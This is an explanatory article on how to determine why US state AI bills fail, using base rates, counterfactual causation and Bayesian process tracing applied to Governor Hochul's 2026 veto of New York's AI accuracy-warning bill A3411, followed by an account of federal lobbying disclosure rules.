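# Why AI bills fail: methods for identifying the causes of stalled and vetoed legislation

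## What would count as the cause of a bill's failure?

In the United States, most new law on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from state legislatures. Their members introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, on subjects from deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) to safety rules for the most powerful models, and most of those bills never become law. Governors veto some, but many more fail because a committee chair never schedules a vote or the session ends before a floor vote. Here, a *stalled bill* is any bill that a governor vetoed, a committee held, leaders never called for a vote, or legislators postponed until it lapsed. The term excludes laws that a legislature passes and then delays before they take effect, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024.

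People who followed a stalled bill usually have an explanation within hours. Sponsors blame the technology companies' lobbyists, opponents blame the text, and others point to the federal government. Each of these explanations is an attribution, meaning a claim about what caused one particular outcome rather than about what usually happens to bills. Attributions matter because a sponsor who thinks bad drafting sank the bill will rewrite it, while one who blames lobbyists will look for allies.

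### Where a bill can die

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's leaders or a rules committee refer it to one or more committees. They can pick a committee whose chair likes the bill or does not. Usually the only record of that choice is a line in the bill's official history with the committee's name and a date.

The bill next goes to the policy committee that handles its subject. If the committee holds a hearing, the record includes testimony, a roll call, and often a staff analysis listing supporters and opponents. In many states, though, the chair can decline to schedule a hearing, and then the bill's history shows no action after the referral. Colorado committees, by contrast, must vote on the bills they receive, and a vote to "postpone indefinitely" ends a bill.

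Bills that would cost the state money also go to a fiscal committee (Appropriations, in many states), whose staff estimate the cost. California's two Appropriations committees put the costlier bills on a "suspense file" and decide on hundreds of them in a single sitting. The members record no vote on the bills they hold there and generally give no public reason.

A bill that clears its committees waits for a place on the floor calendar. Leaders decide which bills come up, as chairs do in committee, a power political scientists call agenda control. A floor defeat leaves a roll call showing how each member voted, but such defeats are rare because leaders seldom call a bill they expect to fail. More often, a bill that fails at this stage is still on the calendar when the session ends.

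The second chamber then repeats the sequence. If it amends the bill, the first chamber has to agree to the changes. Successive versions of the text stay on the public record, so a researcher can see what changed and when, though not necessarily who asked for the changes.

The governor acts last and can sign or veto the bill. A governor who vetoes a bill normally gives reasons in a veto message, and this is the only stage at which a decision-maker routinely explains a bill's failure in writing. Most bills that fail do so in committee, so written reasons exist for only a small share of them. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts 210 AI bills by how far each had got, which shows where bills failed but not why.

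### How often bills fail

Most bills on any subject fail. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills become law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. AI bills pass at about the same rate, although the figure depends on which bills a source counts. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the firm's final totals for 2025, under a definition broad enough to include budget items, study committees and self-driving cars. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* uses the annual lists of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. CAID (2026), a data analytics center at the University of Denver, counted Colorado bills with AI as their main subject.

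| What the count covers | Introduced | Passed or enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| All states, 2024 (MultiState) | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| All states, 2019–2024 (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) | 888 | 142 | 16% |
| Private-sector bills, 42 states, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 | about 9% |
| Colorado, AI as main subject, 2021 to early 2026 (CAID) | 38 | 13 | 34% |

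These numbers depend heavily on definitions. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures listed 589 private-sector AI bills for 2025. That is nearly three times the Future of Privacy Forum's total for the same year. The numbers also depend on which kinds of law are counted. Only 28 of the 144 laws from 2025 placed specific mandates on private developers or businesses that use AI, while 67 dealt with deepfakes.

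Some apparent failures result from how bills are counted. New York legislators usually introduce the same bill in both chambers, and when one version becomes law, the other is counted as a failure even though nobody opposed it. This explains a little of New York's record, which Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn put at 128 AI bills and 3 approvals over six years. A bill can also be counted as failed too early. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so a bill that stalled in 2025 could often come back in 2026.

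The 2026 counts are less complete. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states at the same point in 2025. Dividing 109 by 1,500 would not give a valid enactment rate, because the two counts use different methods and several legislatures still had months left in session. California, for example, later enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, as Jones (2026) noted in December in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

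Congress passes only a few percent of its bills, a far smaller share than the states do. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found that members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and enacted none. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only one federal law enacted by the end of 2025 with implications for private AI companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without the subject's consent. In late September 2026, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

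Because most bills fail, a bill's failure is weak evidence that it had organized opponents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of bills with organized opponents fail, and 85 percent of bills without them. Failure is then only 1.12 times as likely for an opposed bill (95 ÷ 85). Someone who thought a bill had a 50 percent chance of having organized opponents should raise that to only about 53 percent on learning that it failed. The stage at which a bill fails is more informative. Governors sign most of the bills that reach them, so a veto, unlike a death in committee, calls for a reason specific to the bill.

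### Four candidate causes

Most explanations of stalled AI bills attribute them to industry influence, drafting flaws, conflict between state and federal authority, or competing priorities. Each of these causes should leave different evidence in the record.

If companies or trade associations stopped a bill, the evidence should show that they opposed it before the decision, that they had access to the decision-maker, and that the bill stalled at a point the decision-maker controlled. A weaker version that the companies accept should do better the following year.

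If poor drafting caused the bill to fail, people with no stake in the outcome, such as legislative staff or academic lawyers, should have raised the same defects. A later bill on the same matter should pass once its sponsor repairs them, even if the companies still object. If a narrower bill passes, however, either poor drafting or industry influence could explain the earlier failure, because narrowing a text often repairs a defect and removes an industry's complaint at the same time.

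Federalism conflict covers the fear that federal law will displace the state's law (preemption) and the fear that the federal government will punish the state for legislating. If these fears cause bills to fail, failures should cluster after a federal threat and on the subjects it covers. Babwah Brennen notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order set aside child safety and data center infrastructure as areas where federal law should not displace state law. Bills on those subjects should therefore have fared better than others.

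A bill fails because of competing priorities when time, staff, money or attention runs short. Such a bill should have few recorded opponents and should have died at the same deadline as many unrelated bills. Legislatures differ widely in capacity. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compared 43 states on a standard index of staff, salaries and days in session. It found that California, New York and Massachusetts, all near the top, introduced many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho introduced one each. But New York approved only 3 of its 128, which suggests that a well-staffed legislature can introduce many bills without finishing most of them.

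### This bill, or bills in general

Whether lobbying causes AI bills to fail is a different question from whether it caused a particular bill to fail. Statisticians call the first a question about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court allowed that the highest dose might meet the first requirement, but found the second unproved in the two test cases.

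Everybody agrees that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, so the specific question is whether the drug caused the diabetes. Courts often use the "but for" test, under which the drug was a cause if she would have stayed well without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had never taken it, and there are several alternatives to compare with, such as no drug, a lower dose or a shorter course. A bill's failure allows even more comparisons. One can compare the lobbying that took place with no lobbying or with the usual amount, and ask whether the bill would have passed that year or ever.

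Data about groups can still narrow the answer. In the invented example, 95 of 100 opposed bills fail, and 85 of the same 100 would have failed without opposition. Opposition therefore caused at least 10 of the 95 failures (95 − 85) and at most 15, the number of bills that would have passed without it. The probability that opposition caused a given failure is between 10/95 and 15/95, or roughly 11 to 16 percent. The exact figure is unknown because opposition may also have helped a few bills pass, for instance by forcing amendments, and we can't tell how many from counts of outcomes.

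Dawid and Musio's general formula for the lower limit on the probability of causation is 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the failure rate with the suspected cause divided by the rate without it. An RR above 2 puts the probability above one half, which is roughly the standard of proof in civil cases. If 85 percent of bills would fail without opposition, opposition cannot double the failure rate, so the lower limit cannot reach one half.

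The calculation depends on two assumptions. The bill has to resemble the bills in the comparison group, and the fact that it attracted opposition must not be evidence of how it would otherwise have done. The second assumption is doubtful for legislation, since lobbyists save their effort for bills with a real chance of passing. Suppose that bills as strong as the one in question fail 20 percent of the time without opposition and 60 percent with it. The lower limit then rises to two thirds, and the upper limit is 100 percent. Most of the dispute about a particular bill is therefore about which other bills it resembles. Even a perfect answer to that question would leave some doubt, because *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) demonstrates that the most extensive possible data on the effects of causes still yield only a range.

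The statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist Guido Imbens argue that a "why did this happen" question, which they call a reverse causal question, generally has no well-defined answer even for somebody with all possible data. The political scientist Pepinsky, trying to explain the result of one Malaysian general election in *Reverse Causal Questions* (2013), stressed their other point, that such questions remain essential to research because they lead people to look for what their existing model leaves out. For example, asking why a popular bill with no recorded opponents died in committee directs attention to the chair, the calendar and the budget, and evidence can then answer a forward question about the effect of each.

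### When either cause was enough

The "but for" test has a basis in philosophy. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), held that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". An outcome depends counterfactually on an earlier event if it would not have occurred without that event.

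A bill's failure is overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose the chair of the policy committee dislikes a bill on AI audits and never schedules a hearing, and the governor has privately told legislative leaders that she would veto it. Without the chair's hostility, the bill would have reached the governor and been vetoed, and without the veto threat, the chair would still have blocked it. By the "but for" test, neither caused the bill's failure, which is absurd, since together they made it certain. The chair's hostility was sufficient in the circumstances, but not necessary.

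Lewis handled such cases by tracing the chain of events. In his example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second doesn't shoot because the first one does. Only the first assassin's act connects, step by step, to the death. Philosophers call this preemption, a term unrelated to federal preemption of state law. Likewise, only the chair's refusal connects to the audit bill's death, so the chair caused it and the governor's threat was an unused backup.

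That verdict is accurate history but poor advice, because a sponsor who responds by getting the bill sent to a friendlier committee will lose it to a veto. The verdict also depends on why the chair held the bill. If the chair was responding to the governor's threat, perhaps to spare the governor an awkward veto, then the threat was also a cause, working through the chair. The bill's official history would be the same either way, showing a referral and no further action.

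Causes can also be necessary without being sufficient. When a bill falls one vote short, each member who could have gone the other way is a necessary cause of its failure, but none of them could have defeated it alone. Many influences are not even necessary for the outcome and only change its odds. Lewis accounted for these by counting an event as a cause if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. A lobbying campaign that raised a bill's chance of failure from 30 to 80 percent would count as a cause, even though the bill might have failed anyway.

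### The reason given and the reason that counted

The reason a governor gives for a veto may not be the one that decided it. Governors write veto messages for several audiences at once, including the bill's supporters, whose votes they may want later. Objecting to the drafting lets a governor share the bill's aim while rejecting its text, and the objection can be sincere without being decisive. An analyst can apply the "but for" test again by asking whether the governor would have signed if the sponsor had fixed the stated defect. Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, set off a long argument of this kind.

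The people who diagnose why bills fail also have interests. Trade associations prefer diagnoses that fault the laws. Jones's summary for the Computer & Communications Industry Association criticizes broad definitions, complex compliance duties and inconsistent state rules, and includes a call for a single national approach. Engine considers inconsistency between states the central problem for startups. These complaints correspond to drafting flaws and federalism conflict, and they imply that a stalled bill deserved to stall.

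Advocates of regulation tend to blame powerful companies, since that explanation takes blame off the sponsor's text and attracts supporters. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, attributes the push for sweeping federal preemption to "Big Tech lobbyists". The memo also disputes the use of base rates. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had cited 1,200 state AI bills as proof of a chaotic patchwork. Hayden answered that only 136 of the 1,136 bills in an earlier count for 2025 had become law, and that 26 of those regulated AI companies directly.

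A diagnosis can be right even when the person offering it has a motive. Companies do lobby, and some AI bills are badly drafted. But hardly anybody has a reason to argue publicly that a bill failed because the committee ran out of time. A sponsor gains nothing by saying so, and an opponent would rather claim a win. Bills therefore probably fail because of competing priorities more often than published explanations suggest.

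## How does process tracing choose between rival explanations?

An analyst who doubts a governor's stated reason for a veto can't rerun the bill's history with one cause removed, so they have to rely on the evidence the decision left. Political scientists call doing this systematically process tracing. The analyst states the rival explanations of a single case, works out what each implies about every stage of the process, collects dated evidence from those stages, and judges how much better the evidence fits one explanation than another.

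New York's bill A3411 is a good test of process tracing because much of the record is public and the reason for its veto is still unsettled. The bill would have required anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026.

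In *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Campbell (2026) reported that Hochul wrote that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She objected that it would cover artistic or expressive content not intended as fact, which might conflict with federal free-speech protections. Campbell also reported that trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had already lobbied against the bill and warned that it could be unconstitutional.

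### Explanations that exclude each other

"The lobbyists won" and "the bill was flawed" can both be true, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. Before weighing the evidence, the analyst has to reword the explanations so that only one of them can be true. For example, a detective with two suspects might list three possibilities: Adam killed the victim alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the spot and Adam did the killing. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics of the probabilistic form of process tracing, discusses this requirement and the related problem of choosing among more than two hypotheses.

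Two hypothetical questions distinguish three explanations for Hochul's veto of A3411. Would she have vetoed the bill if nobody had lobbied her? If so, the veto came from her office's *own judgment*. If not, would she still have vetoed it if her lawyers had found the lobbyists' argument unsound? If so, the explanation is *pressure*. If not, it is a *borrowed argument*, meaning that the veto required both the lobbyists' objection and her lawyers' finding that it was sound.

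Every possible history of the veto falls under exactly one of these headings. "Own judgment" is the broadest, since it covers any motive apart from lobbying, including worry about the federal government. It also includes the case where lobbying and another motive would each have been enough, because Hochul would then have vetoed the bill even without the lobbying.

### What each explanation implies

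All three explanations predict much the same events in the legislature. Lawmakers who like a bill will pass it whether or not the governor's later objection is sincere, so the lopsided vote is almost no help in identifying the cause of the veto.

The explanations differ in what must have happened after the bill left the legislature. Pressure and borrowed argument both require that opponents reached the governor before November 20, and borrowed argument also requires that they gave her the objection she relied on. Own judgment requires neither, but neither would rule it out, because trade groups write against bills whether or not the governor needs persuading.

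The explanations differ most in what they imply about events inside the governor's office. If the veto reflected her office's own judgment, her lawyers should have found the problem in their own review. If she borrowed the argument, they should have checked a lobbyist's claim and agreed with it. If pressure caused the veto, their legal advice should have made no difference, and they may even have recommended signing.

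If company pressure caused the veto, Hochul would also be expected to refuse a repaired bill that the companies still disliked. The other explanations do not imply that she would refuse.

### Collecting dated evidence

Dates matter because a cause has to come before its effect, and because a bill's text changes. New York adds a letter to the bill number each time sponsors amend it, and the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) reproduces the opening of all three versions. Vanel introduced the original in January 2025. According to Plural Policy, a legislative tracking service, A3411A followed on May 19 and A3411B on June 9. The legislature passed A3411B, but some of the written opposition addressed earlier versions.

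Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the changes, which mostly favored the companies. The sponsors narrowed the definition of a generative AI system and cut the penalty from $25,000 to $1,000 per violation. The original bill required a warning that would "consistently apprise the user" that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", and the final text dropped "consistently" and "inappropriate". The firm gives March 9, 2026 as the date of passage.

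The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology and communications firms, wrote to the Assembly's science and technology committee opposing the bill on May 28, 2025 (CCIA, 2025), and asked Hochul for a veto on August 25, 2026 (CCIA, 2026). The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, had sent its own veto request two weeks earlier. Hochul called up the bill in mid-November, in a batch of 61. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counted 21 vetoes and 40 signatures in that batch, and the vetoed bills also included measures on homeowners' gardens and utility rates.

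Campbell also found in state lobbying records that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied the governor on the measure. The records don't show which side they took because New York asks lobbyists for bill numbers but not positions, an omission Reinvent Albany criticizes in *NY Should Report Lobbyists' Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026).

### The four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by its certainty and uniqueness. Certainty is how sure we should be of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and uniqueness is how surprising the evidence would be if the explanation were false. Combining these properties gives four tests, which Bennett and Checkel tabulate in *Process Tracing*.

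Process tracing tests differ in certainty, meaning the evidence should appear if the explanation is true, and uniqueness, meaning rival explanations would be unlikely to produce it. A *straw-in-the-wind* test has little of either, so its result slightly raises or lowers confidence in an explanation. A *hoop* test has certainty without uniqueness, so failing it eliminates an explanation, but rivals may pass it too. A *smoking-gun* test has uniqueness without certainty, so passing it strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does not rule the explanation out. A *doubly decisive* test has both, so passing it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

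The table uses invented probabilities to show how the tests differ. The last two columns are likelihood ratios, which are the probability of a result if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. For the hoop test, the ratio is 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9, if the evidence is found and 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1, if it is not.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
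|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

The pressure explanation passes a hoop test because the veto requests reached Hochul almost three months before she acted. Lobbying that began only after the veto would have ruled the explanation out. Passing the test adds little support, though, because trade associations oppose so many technology bills.

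CCIA's August 2026 letter accidentally created a possible smoking gun. It repeated much of the 2025 letter word for word and still attacked the words "consistently" and "inappropriate", which the sponsors had removed more than a year earlier. If Hochul had objected to those words too, we could be fairly confident that her staff had copied the complaint, because the words were not in the final bill. The passages that Campbell quotes contain no such mistake, but that hardly counts against copying, since a careful lawyer would have checked the letter against the bill.

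In practice, the categories blur. If an analyst isn't sure that the evidence would have survived, or that rival explanations couldn't have produced it, the test is only a straw in the wind, even if it was meant to be stronger.

### Comparing the letters with the veto message

Trade groups and the governor made overlapping objections, but the overlap doesn't prove that the groups influenced her. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed A3411-A, arguing that its requirements were vague, its definition of AI covered a huge range of businesses, and it raised major First Amendment concerns. In her message, Hochul also objected to the bill's breadth and raised constitutional concerns. CCIA likewise argued that courts have sometimes treated mandatory warning labels as compelled speech, meaning speech that the government unconstitutionally forces on someone.

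The closest verbal match to Hochul's veto message comes from a group that made no constitutional argument. American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), the August 11 veto request, complained of "a one-size-fits-all notice across materially different technologies and use cases". The letter also asked for a rule fitted to the context of each application, and Hochul faulted the bill for applying "regardless of context". But "one-size-fits-all" is a stock phrase in arguments about regulation. If Hochul routinely uses it when no lobbyist has, the match is almost no evidence that the letter influenced her. A researcher could check this by searching her earlier veto messages.

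The differences between the veto requests and Hochul's objections are just as informative. Both requests discussed voice systems, which have no screen on which to display a notice, and users' tendency to ignore warnings they see too often. Hochul's most specific objection, about artistic and expressive works, appears in neither request, nor in NetChoice's summary of its own letter. Its absence somewhat favors the explanation that she relied on her own judgment. That inference is weaker because the Motion Picture Association and Netflix had an obvious reason to raise the subject, and one of them may have done so.

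The constitutional argument was open to dispute. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a federal district court had upheld another New York disclosure law, which requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, though that ruling was on appeal. A cautious lawyer could have doubted A3411 without any influence from industry, but the state's recent win makes it harder to argue that the Constitution compelled a veto.

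### What Hochul did with other technology bills

A governor's other decisions show whether she usually gives an industry what it asks for. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) identified three bills that technology groups wanted Hochul to veto in June 2025. The bills covered safety plans for AI developers, the use of health data, and warning labels on social media.

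She signed two of the three. The social media bill is the closest comparison, because NetChoice had also asked her to veto it as compelled speech. According to Orleans Hub's *NY will require warning labels on social media platforms for young users* (2025), a press release from her office, she signed it after negotiating a chapter amendment. In this New York practice, the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes the following year.

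Hochul handled the AI safety bill the same way. She wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*), and she fixed the problem through amendments. When she vetoed the health data bill, its sponsors wrote that she had "put the interests of Big Tech over protecting regular New Yorkers" (Krueger and Rosenthal, 2025, *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*).

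In 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on new data centers and signed a law restricting chatbot features for users under 18. *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026) reports that four days after vetoing A3411, she signed a five-year ban on toys that use AI chatbots, such as talking dolls and stuffed animals.

This record counts against the claim that Hochul simply obeys technology companies. It is easier to reconcile with the claim that they pressured her on one particular bill. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her long practice of balancing progressive policies against industry-sponsored ones, and a governor who does this might sign popular child-safety bills and give companies a less visible win. The record also does not rule out that she was worried about the federal government, because President Trump's December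 2025 order on state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

Hochul's habit of amending bills also counts against the reasons she gave. Clark reported that she negotiated chapter amendments for at least five bills in the same November batch. An exemption for artistic works looks easy to write, so if the lack of one was the real obstacle, she could have asked for it. Perhaps she did and the sponsors refused, or perhaps her staff had too many bills to negotiate. Vanel told Campbell that he thought he had already worked out flexible language with the industry and hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul's office in 2027.

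### Putting numbers on the evidence

Conflicting evidence is hard to weigh by intuition. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, weigh it with Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for how evidence should change a belief. In an appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, they return to Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites and replace its process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities.

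For two mutually exclusive explanations, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

The prior odds are how much more likely one explanation seemed than the other before the analyst looked at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterward. Multiplying the likelihoods of separate pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent of each other under each explanation. With three explanations, the analyst multiplies the likelihoods for each one and compares the products.

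The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each entry is a guess at how probable the evidence would be if the explanation at the top were true.

| Evidence | Own judgment | Pressure | Borrowed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade groups lobbied against the bill before the veto | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hochul gave a free-speech reason that trade groups had also given | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| She raised artistic works, which the trade groups' known objections leave out | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
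| She vetoed the bill instead of signing it with an amendment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| She signed other technology bills that industry opposed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Probability, if all three began as equally likely | 35% | 26% | 39% |

The second row favors borrowed argument because that explanation almost requires a shared reason, though a lawyer working alone could easily think of the First Amendment too. The fourth row favors pressure because companies that want no law at all gain more from a veto than from an amendment.

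The five pieces of evidence barely change the probability of each explanation from its initial 33 percent. Pressure is three quarters as likely as own judgment (0.018 ÷ 0.024) and two thirds as likely as a borrowed argument. With these numbers, nobody could responsibly conclude that lobbying killed the bill, or that it didn't. Borrowed argument and pressure have a combined probability of 65 percent, so it is somewhat more likely than not that the lobbying made a difference. But their combined probability was 67 percent at the start, so the evidence adds no support for that conclusion.

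### Counting one clue three times

Suppose an analyst notices that three letters made the free-speech argument before Hochul did, two from CCIA, in 2025 and 2026, and one from NetChoice. The analyst might naturally enter the second row of the table three times, once for each match. The products would then be 0.0060 for own judgment, 0.0065 for pressure and 0.0219 for borrowed argument, and the probability of a borrowed argument would rise from 39 to 64 percent.

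The analyst learns almost nothing new from CCIA's 2026 letter because it is nearly the same as the 2025 one. Anyone who has read the first can predict the second, whichever explanation is true. Trade associations also share lawyers' arguments and often members. The analyst should therefore ask how probable each clue is given both the explanation *and the clues already counted*. For CCIA's second letter, that probability is close to 1 under every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is also close to 1.

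Ordinary political arguments also often count the same evidence more than once, even when no one uses numbers. Ten news stories that all quote one lobbyist amount to one piece of evidence, and so do a veto message and a press release that repeats it. Analysts of AI bills should be especially wary of matching wording, because opponents circulate similar text in many states.

### The document that is missing

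The most useful document would be the advice that Hochul's lawyers gave her on A3411, with its date and any letters they attached. If they recommended signing and she vetoed the bill anyway, pressure would become a much more likely explanation. If they identified the artistic-works problem on their own, that would support the explanation that she relied on her own judgment. If they credited a lobbyist's letter in their memo and explained why its legal argument was correct, that would point to a borrowed argument. That memo would be as close to a doubly decisive test as the case allows, though officials sometimes write memos to justify decisions they have already made.

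Researchers probably won't find internal memoranda from the New York governor's office in the public archive. The governor's counsel collects the letters and memoranda that people send about each bill in a file called a jacket, and veto jackets survive for almost every year since 1926, according to New York State Library's *Bill, Veto and Recall Jackets*. They hold opinions from state agencies, lobbyists, companies and private citizens, but New York State Archives' *Bill and Veto Jackets* states that they never contain the office's internal memoranda.

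The jacket for A3411 would still be worth reading because it might contain a letter from the Motion Picture Association or Netflix. Such a letter would show whether the sender opposed the bill and whether it raised the issue of artistic works before Hochul did. If it raised the issue first, the third row of the table would no longer favor the own-judgment explanation. Jackets usually reach the State Archives in the year after the session, and until then researchers can ask the legislative secretary to the governor's counsel for them.

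The absence of a document isn't evidence if the archive never holds that kind of document. Under all three explanations, we should expect not to find a memo in which Hochul admits to pressure, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The absence of opposition letters from the bill jacket would be evidence, because opponents' letters normally go there.

### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that the probabilities are subjective. An activist who starts out 60 percent sure that pressure was the cause, and splits the rest evenly among the other explanations, will end up at 51 percent using the same table, while someone who started with equal probabilities will end up at 26 percent. Neither has made a mathematical mistake. Researchers usually respond by running the calculation with several starting probabilities and reporting which conclusions hold up. Here the evidence is too weak to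 bring the two people to agreement.

Sensitivity analysis also shows which facts would be most useful to find. If a reporter learned that Hochul's office had offered an amendment and the sponsors had turned it down, the veto would no longer be evidence for or against pressure, and the fourth row would drop out of the table. The probability of pressure would fall from 26 to 15 percent, with own judgment at 40 percent and a borrowed argument at 45 percent. Calling Vanel's office to ask about an amendment could therefore change the result more than collecting another dozen opposition letters.

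Some scholars think that numbers such as 0.6 lend false precision to guesses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book on the method, argues that Bayesian logic helps even people who prefer to apply it informally. He recalls the political scientist Macartan Humphreys telling him that Bayesian analysis reveals the judgments researchers had to make anyway. That seems right for A3411. Someone who says "lobbyists killed the bill" has made an unstated judgment about how Hochul would have acted without them.

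Hindsight is a harder problem, because everyone who studies the veto knows how it ended and can easily decide afterward that the evidence they have is what their favorite explanation implied. Researchers can guard against this by writing down their tests before they see the evidence. Some Bayesians consider this less essential, because what a clue implies doesn't depend on when anyone found it, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends research that goes back and forth between theory and evidence. But people who estimate likelihoods after the fact can still fool themselves, and advance predictions make that harder.

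Two such tests are available for Hochul. She has until the end of 2026 to decide on a data center moratorium stricter than her own, which technology firms strongly oppose. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want her to sign it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a governor who yields to technology companies would veto the bill 80 percent of the time, and that one who doesn't would still veto it 50 percent of the time because the state already has a moratorium. A veto would then favor the view that Hochul yields by only 1.6 to 1, while a signature would count against it by 2.5 to 1. Either result would be evidence about her general habits more than about A3411.

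A successor bill would be a more direct test. If Vanel returns in 2027 with a bill that exempts artistic works and Hochul signs it despite the trade groups' continued opposition, the pressure explanation will look much weaker. If she vetoes it for a new reason, that explanation will look much stronger. If the exemption leads the trade groups to drop their opposition, her signature will fit all three explanations.

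## What do lobbying disclosures show about influence?

Like many other jurisdictions, New York records which bills lobbyists worked on but not which side they took. Most American lobbying laws require people to disclose who pays for access to officials, but researchers need other evidence to determine whether that access changed anything. The filings are still the natural place to start because they exist even for bills that died without a hearing.

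### What a federal filing contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying of Congress and senior executive branch officials. According to the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who is paid to lobby, makes more than one contact with these officials for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A company that employs lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500.

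Every quarter, each registrant reports its lobbyists' names, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the specific issues they worked on, including bill numbers. A bill number alone isn't enough, because one bill can contain dozens of unrelated provisions and a client may care about only one of them. The report also gives a single total for the quarter, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.

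The lobbying disclosure form has no space for the client's position, the members of Congress whom the lobbyists met, the dates of the meetings or the amount spent on each bill. Filers can also leave out the cost of advertising. In one of the guidance's examples, a corporation that wants a new bypass plans a campaign urging citizens to contact their representatives. It has to report the cost of planning the campaign, but not the cost of running the ads.

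Two companies' totals may not cover the same activities. Some filers can choose to use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, and those who do cannot subtract these costs. A company fighting a bill in Sacramento could therefore report higher "federal" spending that quarter.

Adding up all the lobbying filings on an issue counts some dollars twice. A company's total already includes its payments to outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying, and those firms and associations report the same money in their own filings.

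### States that record positions

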